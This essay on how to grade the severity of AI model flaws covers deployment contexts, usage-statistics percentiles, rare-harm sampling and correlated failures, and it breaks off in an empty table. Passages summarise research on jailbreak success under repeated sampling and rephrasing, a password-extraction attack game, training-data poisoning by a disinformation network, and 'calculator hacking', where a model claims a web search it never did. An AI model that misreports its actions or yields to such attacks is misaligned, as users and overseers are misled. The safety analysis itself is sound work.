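A company that uses its own model should be able to describe the deployment context fully, but it may not. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an argument by Google DeepMind that a model was safe for "internal deployment". The reviewers could infer that employees might use the model, but couldn't find comprehensive details about which teams would use it, for what purposes or under what oversight. A developer that leaves out such details about its own staff's use is unlikely to have a complete description of how the public uses its chatbot.

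Some uses fall outside any declared context. If a patient asks the homework tutor how many micrograms are in half a milligram, the question is outside the tutor's operational design domain, so under Khlaaf's proposal nobody would have assessed it. The AI Act handles this case better because it requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A grader could apply the same test to a tutor, whether or not the law required it.

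European law can also transfer responsibility to a company that changes a system's use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers from using its assistant Copilot to screen job applicants, but an employee does it anyway. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

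An employer that puts a system to a new use can pay someone to assess that use, but a patient at home can't, so the developer has to do the grading for private users by default. It would be sensible for the developer to assume an ordinary member of the public with no professional checking the output, since most private users are in that position. For a flaw that affects arithmetic, the grade will often be a 5.

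### How finely to divide contexts

One of the 17 applications in Khlaaf's sample list, "human health", covers both use in a hospital and use by a patient at home. A single assessment for human health would have to give both uses the same grade. Khlaaf's category for people would separate them, because it records the role of a human checker.

Fixing the application doesn't by itself make the assessment short. Khlaaf's list has 16 human roles, six broad kinds of vector, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 12,768 combinations for one application, although an assessor could dismiss most of them quickly.

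A very narrow context is easier to check but covers little. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes a language model that counts how many times someone flipped a coin in a short text. Its operational design domain includes only texts with at most two flips. The boundary is less obvious for most products. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operational design domain from data, partly because the domain remains hard to define.

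A practical rule would be to split a context only when its parts would get different grades. If the hospital has no pharmacist on duty at night, days and nights should be separate contexts. Two wards that use the same drugs and the same checks can share one grade.

The effect of splitting a context depends on how the grader measures credibility. If the grader applies a threshold per wrong answer, splitting can never lower the highest grade. This is because the chance of death over the whole context is an average over its parts, so at least one part must have a chance at least as high as the average.

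If the threshold for a credible outcome applies per year of use, splitting a deployment into smaller contexts can lower every grade. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a one in 10,000 chance of a death from the flaw in a year, and a death counts as credible if its probability is at least one in 1,000. A death is then not credible at any single hospital, but it is credible for the whole group, which has about a 9.5% chance of at least one. A developer who could choose both the contexts and the exposure could therefore remove deaths from the grades by dividing customers into small enough groups.

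### Lowering a grade by narrowing the stated use

A developer could also lower a grade by adding a sentence to the terms of service. If a general chatbot's terms prohibit medical use, the grader can exclude the patient at home, and the grade for the decimal-point error might fall from 5 to 1. The unchanged model would still pose the same danger to anyone who hadn't read the terms.

The European Commission's draft tries to prevent providers from stating false limits on use. A provider can't exclude high-risk uses merely by saying so if its examples or product positioning promote them. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. This discourages false limits, because the provider has to give up advertising to the customers it claims to exclude, but it doesn't stop those customers from using the product.

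A stated limit on deployment deserves more weight if it affects what people can do. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that all AI applications would benefit from operational design domains, partly because a written boundary helps developers build software that detects when a system is outside it. For instance, a system that recognises people from images could reject a picture taken in complete darkness.

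Text is harder to sort in this way. "Convert 0.5 milligrams to micrograms" could come from a pupil doing chemistry homework or a nurse preparing an injection. The tutor could refuse all such questions, which would make it useless for part of the syllabus, or answer them all and sometimes mislead the nurse. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same difficulty with phishing emails. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that controls on AI agents have to be outside the model, because the model's input doesn't show what the user intends or has authority to do.

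Some stated deployment contexts do limit who uses a system. A company that sells its AI tutor only through schools and checks who has an account makes it less likely that a patient will use it, so it would be unfair to give that tutor the same grade as a chatbot open to everyone. The grader still has to find out how much use falls outside the stated purpose, because even a tiny share can matter.

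Suppose the tutor makes a million conversion errors a year, and one in 10,000 of them reaches a patient at home asking about a real dose. Each of those 100 errors has a one in 40 chance of causing a death, so together they cause 2.5 expected deaths a year. Averaged over all the tutor's errors, the chance of death is one in 400,000, far below the threshold of one in 10,000, so the grader has to treat those 100 answers as a separate context.

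## Setting the grade from usage statistics

The homework tutor's terms of service don't reveal how many patients ask it about their medicines, but records of its use might. A grader with such records could set aside the stated deployment context and grade a flaw by what people actually do with the model:

1. Take a random sample of the uses in which the flaw could appear.
2. Sort the sample into contexts, such as cooking, homework and medicine at home.
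3. Grade the flaw in each context by its worst credible outcome there.
4. Combine those grades into one, according to how common each context is.

For the last step, the grader could take the median grade, a high percentile, or the worst grade among contexts above a minimum share of use. Under each option, a lethal context determines the grade only if it is common enough, so each replaces premise 4 in the argument for giving almost every flaw a 5.

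This method is a proposal. Neither the OECD's definitions nor MIT's tracker accounts for how common a use is, and FIRST excludes the number of affected customers from CVSS. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's new law on AI models, Matias and Zhang (2026) write that no standards exist for AI incidents.

### How the percentile decides the grade

Suppose a developer samples conversations in which people ask the model to convert units, and the misplaced decimal point gets these grades:

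| Grade in context | Share of uses | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 100% |

To find a percentile, the grader goes down the table until the running total reaches it. The median is 1, the 99th percentile is 3 and the 99.95th is 5, so three graders who agreed on every fact about the flaw could report three different grades by choosing different percentiles. Every percentile above 90 and up to 99.9 gives a 3, and every higher one gives a 5.

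The mean grade is 1.4, but it has no clear interpretation because the grades only rank harms by severity, and a 5 isn't five times as bad as a 1.

A percentile doesn't rise merely because more people use the model, since it depends only on the share of conversations at each grade. It can also separate flaws that would all get a 5 under premise 4. Suppose each of a developer's 100 flaws has at least one context in which it deserves a 5, but only 20 of them have more than 1% of their uses in such contexts. At the 99th percentile, only those 20 get a 5. If the other 80 are spread evenly over the lower grades, 81% of pairs of flaws have different grades. A percentile that is too low crowds the grades at the bottom instead. At the median, for example, a flaw that is harmless in most conversations gets a 1.

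Unlike percentiles, the minimum-share rule has the weakness that its grade depends on how finely the grader divides contexts. With a minimum of 0.05%, the decimal-point flaw gets a 5 if the grader treats the dangerous 0.1% as one context. If the grader divides it into 20 contexts, one for each type of medicine, each has a share of 0.005% and the rule excludes them all. The grade falls to 3, even though usage hasn't changed. The 99.95th percentile is still 5, because dividing a context doesn't change the total share of uses with each grade.

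Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in usage data from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations, so the others averaged about 0.025% each. A rule that counted only tasks with at least a 0.1% share would exclude a task of that average size, however dangerous an error in it might be.

### What counts as a use

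The grader also has to choose which conversations to include when calculating the percentages. Suppose only 1% of all conversations include a unit conversion. If the grader counts every conversation and gives a 1 to those without a conversion, the share graded 5 falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. The 99.95th percentile drops from 5 to 3, and the 99th from 3 to 1. Counting every conversation would make any flaw in a rarely used skill look mild, so it is better to count only those in which the flaw could appear.

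Counting people instead of messages can change the result too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025 by the maker of ChatGPT, gives estimates both ways:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

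The first of the two suicide figures counts users who explicitly indicated possible planning or intent, while the second also includes messages with implicit signs.

Suppose a flaw makes the model agree with delusions, and a grader gives it a 5 for people with signs of psychosis or mania and a 3 for everyone else. At the 99.95th percentile, the flaw gets a 5 if the grader counts users and a 3 if the grader counts messages. Counting users seems better here because the harm can build up over many messages to the same person. For the decimal-point flaw, counting unit conversions makes more sense because each one is a separate chance of an error.

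A small share of users can still be a large number of people. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. If 0.07% of a billion people showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 700,000 people. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates.

Usage shares also change with the calendar. Until recently, Anthropic's reports on the economic uses of Claude each drew on a seven-day sample, such as February 5–12 for the *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sampled conversations continuously and found that personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more medical questions. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

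Suppose tax questions make up 0.02% of use on an average day in May and 0.16% on April 14. A flaw that is dangerous only in tax questions would affect a grade set at the 99.9th percentile if the sample came from April 14, but not if it came from May. A grader should therefore sample a whole year, or grade a seasonal flaw by its worst season if developers can repair it before that season.

### What studies of usage have measured

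Most published usage data sort conversations by topic or task, which is little help in judging what depends on the answer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026, sorted by topic and by whether the user was asking for information, having the chatbot do something, or expressing a view or feeling. For an earlier edition, OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations at random from each month, or 1.8 million in all. OpenAI reported in August that practical guidance was among the leading uses, but that category could include both a question about a recipe and a question about a dose.

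Anthropic's studies of particular kinds of work have a similar limitation. In one, Anthropic examined what kind of work about 235,000 people did with its coding agent, Claude Code, and whether that work succeeded, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. For a study of scientific research released in November 2026, it examined 207,049 sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions. An error in analysing data might spoil a student's practice exercise or a drug trial.

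A Stanford University group, one of three outside teams in a pilot programme that Anthropic describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, came closer to sorting uses by their stakes. Each team studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), reports that 56% of the conversations the researchers could assess reached the "consequential" level or higher. Anthropic describes consequential work as affecting others or being hard to undo.

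The median conversation in the Stanford sample is consequential, so a grader can't assume that typical use is trivial. But "consequential" covers far more than injury or death. An email that embarrasses a colleague counts because it affects others and is hard to take back, though it might be only a 1 or 2 on the severity scale.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated conversations for their potential to cause "disempowerment", in which a chatbot leads someone to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95%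 of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for a distorted view of reality, which includes cases where Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The rating for this kind of harm is therefore below severe at the 99.9th percentile but severe at the 99.95th. The rating also depends on the exact percentile in the invented figures for the decimal-point flaw, so this sensitivity isn't an artefact of that example.

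These ratings describe conversations as they happened, including how the model behaved. A grader assessing what a different flaw could do needs information about the setting instead. Sharma and colleagues provide some of it by also rating how vulnerable the users were. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A flaw that is dangerous only to such users would get its top grade at the 99.9th percentile but not at the 99th.

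The overall rate also averages over subjects with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about healthcare and wellness, compared with less than 1% in software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations. If programmers started using Claude much more, the overall rate could fall even if the risk within each subject stayed the same.

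*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies AI agents through their tools instead of conversations. A tool lets an agent do something specific, such as read a database or send an email. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model matched each tool to a type of work, and Stein then ranked the stakes using a US government survey in which workers report how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer.

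Most tools that let agents act, rather than only read or analyse, supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception. The number of public packages with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found tools for managing medication and steering drones.

A grader could use these rankings only as a rough guide, because they rank occupations rather than tasks and come from a survey about usual results rather than the worst credible ones. Stein notes that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less risky parts of the work, so a medical tool might process images but not authorise prescriptions.

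The study also measures use indirectly, through downloads. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages that contain the tools, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. A tool downloaded once and run a million times would therefore count less than one downloaded twice and never run.

### Uses missing from the data

Business use is the largest obvious gap. OpenAI's Signals data cover only the types of account that individuals generally manage, and Anthropic's outside researchers received no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers (an API lets other companies build a model into their products). OpenAI publishes separate figures on how organisations adopt its products, but these cover industries and business functions, not the stakes of each use. Even a very large consumer sample would probably miss a hospital that has built a model into its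 dosing software.

A developer can't sample conversations that a customer has arranged for it not to keep. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, business and API customers don't share data for training unless they opt in, so a sample of training data alone would contain few of their conversations. OpenAI's earlier sample also left out people who had opted out of training and those who said they were under 18, such as a teenager asking how many painkillers to take.

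Developers have even less information about how open-weight models are used, since anyone can download these models and run them on their own computer. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from every organisation involved in a deployment, because the original developer of an open-weight model has difficulty observing incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open-weight models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads; such a worm would not appear in a chatbot company's usage statistics.

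Missing uses matter more at high percentiles. Suppose the sample represents 90% of all conversions and has the grades in the table, and nobody knows anything about the other 10%. The 99th percentile for the whole is 3 if the unseen uses all deserve a 1, and 5 if they all deserve a 5. The median is 1 either way. In general, if a share u of uses is missing, the grader can't use the sample to rule out a 5 at any percentile above 1 − u. To rule out a 5 at the 99.95th percentile, the grader would need information on at least 99.95% of uses, even before allowing for sampling error.

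Even when the developer has a conversation, it may not reveal the stakes, because a pupil and a nurse can make identical requests. Similarly, a browser tool can order socks or move someone's savings. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over Stein's study period, and Stein warns that tool tracking will reveal less about particular sectors if this continues. Conversations also rarely show what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found evidence in 0.048% of conversations that a distorted belief had taken hold, but they think this is probably an underestimate because people who act on bad advice may never return to tell Claude.

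Privacy rules remove some of the rarest contexts by design. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the outside teams' studies, in which Claude read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it. The system grouped similar answers into clusters and showed the researchers only descriptions and counts. It dropped clusters with too few users or conversations, or merged them with others. Anthropic intends to raise the minimum substantially, which would protect users better but hide more of the contexts that matter at the 99.95th percentile.

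Readers can sometimes work out part of what is missing. If a developer published shares for grades 1 to 3 that added up to 99.9% and suppressed the rest, readers would know that 0.1% of uses had a higher grade, but not whether those uses were grade 4 or 5.

Anthropic also edited or removed some clusters by hand, mostly because they described how users got around its safeguards. In the Stanford data, the edited or removed clusters made up 1.9% of the clusters Anthropic reviewed but 4.28% of the conversations. That 4.28% is more than 40 times the share that separates a grade of 3 from a grade of 5 in the example. There are good reasons not to publish such descriptions, but a regulator grading misuse would need to see them.

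Other errors can push the grade up. Anthropic warns that Claude's cluster descriptions tend to overstate harm, and that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if the question doesn't allow it to decline. The company recommends fixed categories, not these descriptions, for measuring how common a harm is. For the decimal-point flaw, a researcher could ask Claude about each conversation, "If a number in this answer were ten times too large, what is the worst that could credibly happen?" and let it choose one of the five grades or "can't tell". The researcher would have to treat every "can't tell" as a missing use.

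### Who should choose the percentile

The choice of percentile determines how many errors may happen in contexts worse than the grade suggests. With ten million conversion errors a year, a grade at the 99th percentile can leave out up to 100,000 of them, and a grade at the 99.95th up to 5,000. In the example, the 99th percentile leaves out the 10,000 errors in contexts where the flaw would be graded 5. If those contexts all resembled the patient at home, where one wrong answer in 40 is fatal, a flaw reported as grade 3 would cause about 250 deaths a year.

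The number of errors that a fixed percentile leaves out grows with use. At a billion errors a year, the 99.95th percentile can leave out up to 500,000. A regulator could cap the number left out at 5,000 whatever the total, but at this volume the percentile would have to rise to 99.9995. Growth in use alone could then raise a flaw's grade, as with a credibility threshold applied to all uses. A fixed percentile avoids this but allows more people to be harmed as use grows, and statistics can't show which approach is preferable.

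A developer that uses the grades only to prioritize its own repairs has a good reason to choose the percentile itself, because it knows how many repairs its engineers can make. If 60 flaws get a 5 and the team can fix 20, the developer could lower the percentile until only about 20 still get a 5. It should still record how many errors the new percentile leaves out.

A developer has a conflict of interest when its grades go to regulators or the public. It sees the distribution before choosing the percentile, so it could turn a 5 into a 3 by using the 99th percentile instead of the 99.95th. The people who bear the risk may also be too few to affect any figure the company tracks. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that people in US "hospital deserts", more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, sent ChatGPT over 580,000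 healthcare messages a week in late 2025. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million. Even if each user sent only one message a week, the messages from hospital deserts would be about 0.07% of the total. For a flaw that can appear in any message, a grade set at the 99.9th percentile leaves out the worst 0.1% of messages, which could include every healthcare message from hospital deserts.

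A regulator or standards body should therefore set the percentile for published grades before anyone has seen the distribution for a particular flaw. The percentile should be the same for every developer so that the grades are comparable. The strongest objection is that an outside body knows too little about how people use the models to choose sensibly. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American digital rights group CDT, recommended that AI companies publish how people use their products, let users donate their data, and try larger data-sharing programmes with researchers.

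Anthropic's pilot shows that outside researchers can at least choose the questions. The company's only say in the findings was a review for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and anything that might help people break its rules. But the work was slow and expensive, and the researchers never saw a conversation from the Claude sample. They first tested their questions on a public set of chats, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude sample. An outside grader in the same position would have to trust the developer on which conversations belonged in the top 0.1%.

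Publishing the share of uses at each grade would make the choice of percentile matter less. A regulator who saw shares of 70%, 20%, 9.9% and 0.1%, along with the number of errors a year, could apply any percentile and would know that a reported grade of 3 left out 10,000 errors in contexts where someone could die.

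## How grading by known context can understate the worst harm

A regulator with the published shares knows only about the uses the developer sampled. Relying on a stated deployment context or on usage statistics keeps grades from clustering at 5 by leaving some uses out, and a use that nobody examined could kill someone. The grade can also be too low when the grader has examined every deployment, because some harms are grave only when added together.

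### Harms too rare for the sample

Suppose a grader examines 10,000 randomly chosen uses and finds none that could have led to a grave outcome. If such uses make up a share p of the total, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The grader can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 0.03%, but that still allows up to about 300,000 such uses in a billion. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". To lower it to one in a billion, the grader would have to examine about 3 billion uses without finding any such use.

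The 300,000 is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that the grader draws uses independently from the whole population and recognises every grave one. If the grader recognises only half of them, the ceiling doubles to 0.06%. If the 10,000 conversations come from 500 people who each keep asking the same kind of thing, the effective sample size is closer to 500, and the ceiling rises to about 0.6%, or 6 million cases in a billion.

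*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in OpenAI's work on predicting a model's misbehaviour before release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance is about 10%. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and an audit after release found none that did. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

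A single test of each context can also miss harms, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

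Rewording a request also mattered, even when the new wording wasn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times. In one example, the chance that the model Phi-4 would explain how to spread xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 versions. That version isn't typical, but a grader who tested only the original wording would have called the model safe.

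Graders can find rare harms with fewer samples by looking where harms are likely and then correcting for that choice. Suppose questions about medicines make up 0.1% of uses. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain about ten of them. A grader who examines 10,000 questions about medicines and finds 20 grave cases, or 0.2%, can multiply that rate by 0.1% to estimate that two uses in a million are grave. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future simulations. Angell and colleagues applied the same principle to answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

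*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten passes a low threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a higher threshold, and one in ten of those passes the highest. The most severe behaviour then has a probability of one in 1,000, but the researcher never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten directly. The paper uses this method to measure how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, sometimes with only 200 tests.

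But their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated artificial prompts and warn against reading the results as rates in real use. More efficient sampling makes the estimate for a chosen set of uses more precise, but it doesn't help if the grader has left the hospital ward out of that set.

### Worst cases that grow with the number of contexts

Missing a few contexts would matter little if the worst of them were only slightly worse than the worst one examined. Whether this is so depends on tail severity, the size of the rare, most serious harms. If the distribution of harms has a "heavy tail", these harms can be far larger than anything in a small sample.

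A common model of a heavy tail is a power law. Suppose harm is measured in deaths or dollars, in units of the smallest harm that counts, and the share of contexts with harm greater than s is s^(−α). The exponent α sets how quickly large harms become rare. Among n contexts, the worst is typically about as bad as the level that one context in n exceeds. Setting s^(−α) equal to 1/n gives

typical worst harm = n^(1/α).

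A grader who examines 10,000 contexts instead of 100 therefore finds a worst case that is typically 100^(1/α) times as bad. That is about 46 times as bad if the exponent α is 1.2, and 10 times if it is 2. If the probability of harm instead fell exponentially with its severity, a much lighter tail, the typical worst case would only double.

Whether the difference changes the grade depends on the scale. Suppose the worst of 100 contexts could cause five casualties and the worst of 10,000 could cause 230. On the scale from the survey of 272 experts, the first is a 3 and the second a 4. On the FAA's air traffic scale, where a single death gets the top grade of 5, both would be a 5 if each included a death. If a scale's top grade starts at a low level of harm, the grade can therefore fail to reflect a heavy tail even when the grader has examined every context.

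The formula fails if harms stop following the power law before they reach the sizes in question. The number of patients harmed at a hospital can't exceed the number of patients there, for example, so examining more hospitals of the same size would eventually stop revealing worse cases. The formula also assumes that the contexts are independent draws from the same distribution of harms. Finally, the worst case in a particular sample can be far from the typical worst case. With an exponent of 1.2, about one sample in 20 has a worst case at least nine times as bad as the median worst case.

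The exponent is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on only the few most extreme cases. With ten such cases and a true exponent of 1.2, the usual estimator has a standard error of about 0.4. An estimate of 0.8 would imply that the worst case grows 316-fold as the number of contexts rises from 100 to 10,000, while an estimate of 1.6 would imply 18-fold growth.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes three mistakes that would each have produced a publishable false result: trusting too small a sample, treating a score with a fixed maximum as if it had no limit, and choosing the cutoff for "extreme" after seeing the results. With checks against all three, the shape of the tail distinguished the toxicity of four language models no better than simpler statistics, such as the average and the size of the worst scores. The paper measured toxicity scores rather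 than deaths or dollars, so it doesn't rule out a heavy tail in the harm that AI errors cause, but it is a good reason to treat 1.2 and 2 as illustrations.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A grader who can't test a billion uses might still forecast rare dangerous behaviour from the most worrying results of a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test question, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows some dangerous behaviour, even if no answer has shown it yet. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer questions.

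Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The riskiest question in 1,000 then has about a 0.4% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. A behaviour the developer would probably miss in a small test becomes likely once enough people use the model.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared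 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

That record would suit a cautious grader, but Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and didn't test what happens when the sources differ. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses would mean forecasting six orders of magnitude beyond it.

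Forecasts were worse in a later test with real users' messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

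Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. The tail's shape can make it too high or too low, depending on whether the scores rise faster or slower than the straight line. A rare kind of question that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low. They demonstrated this with a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

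This may explain why the two tests disagree. Jones and colleagues had a model generate all the questions about a substance from one instruction, so the questions were probably quite alike. Real conversations include more unusual kinds of question. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case accurately, but they randomly divided 7,725 rephrased versions of the same 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set, so few kinds of request could have been missing from the test. A forecast seems trustworthy when the grader has already sampled every kind of use that matters, but a grader who relies on a known context usually can't be sure of having done so.

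Random variation usually makes the forecast too high, but this doesn't protect against the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that such overprediction is "not a reliable margin", because its size varies with the sample and the model. They propose training the model until the forecast fits it, which reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. In a version without their safeguard against raising the risk, the model became more predictable, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

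### Uses that change after grading

Even a complete record of use covers only past use. In the invented figures for the decimal-point flaw, 0.1% of conversions were in contexts where the flaw would be graded 5, so its grade at the 99th percentile was 3. If a pharmacy chain then built the model into its app and that share rose to 2%, the grade at the 99th percentile would rise to 5, even though the model had not changed.

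Williams and colleagues list several reasons why usage changes, including new applications, world events, the season and new tools connected to the model. Their results suggest that these changes are often modest over a few months. In their forecasts for GPT-5.4, differences between old and new conversations accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. The largest total error was 21-fold and seems to have come mainly from a simulation that didn't reproduce the real product closely enough.

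Much older data were still somewhat useful. Forecasts based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations. These figures are encouraging for a grader who wants to know how common ordinary misbehaviour is.

These results are less encouraging for the worst harms. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show what would happen if a new model could do something quite different from its predecessor. Jones and colleagues mention that people might give a more capable model more serious work and that attackers might adapt to the model. In either case, the new uses would be more dangerous than the old ones.

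Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of uses can be almost identical by common statistical measures of difference and still have very different extremes. Their construction adds a new kind of use that makes up two of n total uses, which would be about two in a billion conversations. Comparing ordinary uses puts no limit on how bad those two could be. A developer who checks only whether overall usage has changed could therefore keep an outdated grade.

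### One flaw in many deployments

When each deployment is graded separately, the grades cover only the harm from that deployment failing alone. Suppose 200 electricity companies, each serving one city, use the same model to manage their networks, and an error by the model can black out a company's whole city. A city-wide power cut is a 2 on the survey's scale, so each company correctly gives the flaw a 2 for its own deployment. But if an unusual date makes the model err at all 200 companies at once, most of the country could lose power. None of the companies' grades covers that outage, which is closer to a 4, for which the survey's example is a nationwide internet blackout.

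As with deaths that come in groups, you can't see the problem from the average. If each of the 200 cities' power companies has a 1% chance of a blackout in a year, there are two blackouts a year on average, whether or not the failures are independent. But if the companies always fail together, most years have no blackouts, and about once a century all 200 cities lose power at the same time.

A new release can spread a flaw to all of a model's users at once. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and persisted in GPT-5.4, at a rate of about 35 per 100,000. A shared data source can also affect competing models. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked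 to Russian military intelligence that planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

Both cases show that one cause can affect many users. Neither involved a simultaneous physical loss like the blackout, so the evidence for joint failure is weaker than the evidence that small samples miss rare harms.

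The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to add together incidents with the same root cause when deciding whether they are serious enough to report. An AI developer could group its customers' reports the same way. Grouping incidents that involve several developers would be harder. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that it would require shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

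### Small harms that add up

Grouping matters even more when no single case is serious. Gomez and colleagues tested this by writing eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then applying them to ten documented incidents. The assessor works through the criteria in order:

| Criterion | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Whether AI was a causal factor, and how confident the assessor is |
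| 2. Scope | Whether existing rules exclude the incident, as they may for military uses |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether it is one of a few types that always count, such as help with a biological weapon |
| 4. Pattern | Whether it shares a root cause with other recent incidents; if so, the assessor judges them together |
| 5. Harm | Whether it did a recognised kind of harm, and whether the severity reached level 4 or 5 |
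| 6. Spread across borders | Whether containing it requires international coordination |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near-miss | Whether a narrowly avoided harm revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries |

An incident can end in one of three ways. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for no international response. Meeting the third criterion leads directly to escalation, as does harm of level 4 or above that spreads across borders. The results were as follows:

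| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
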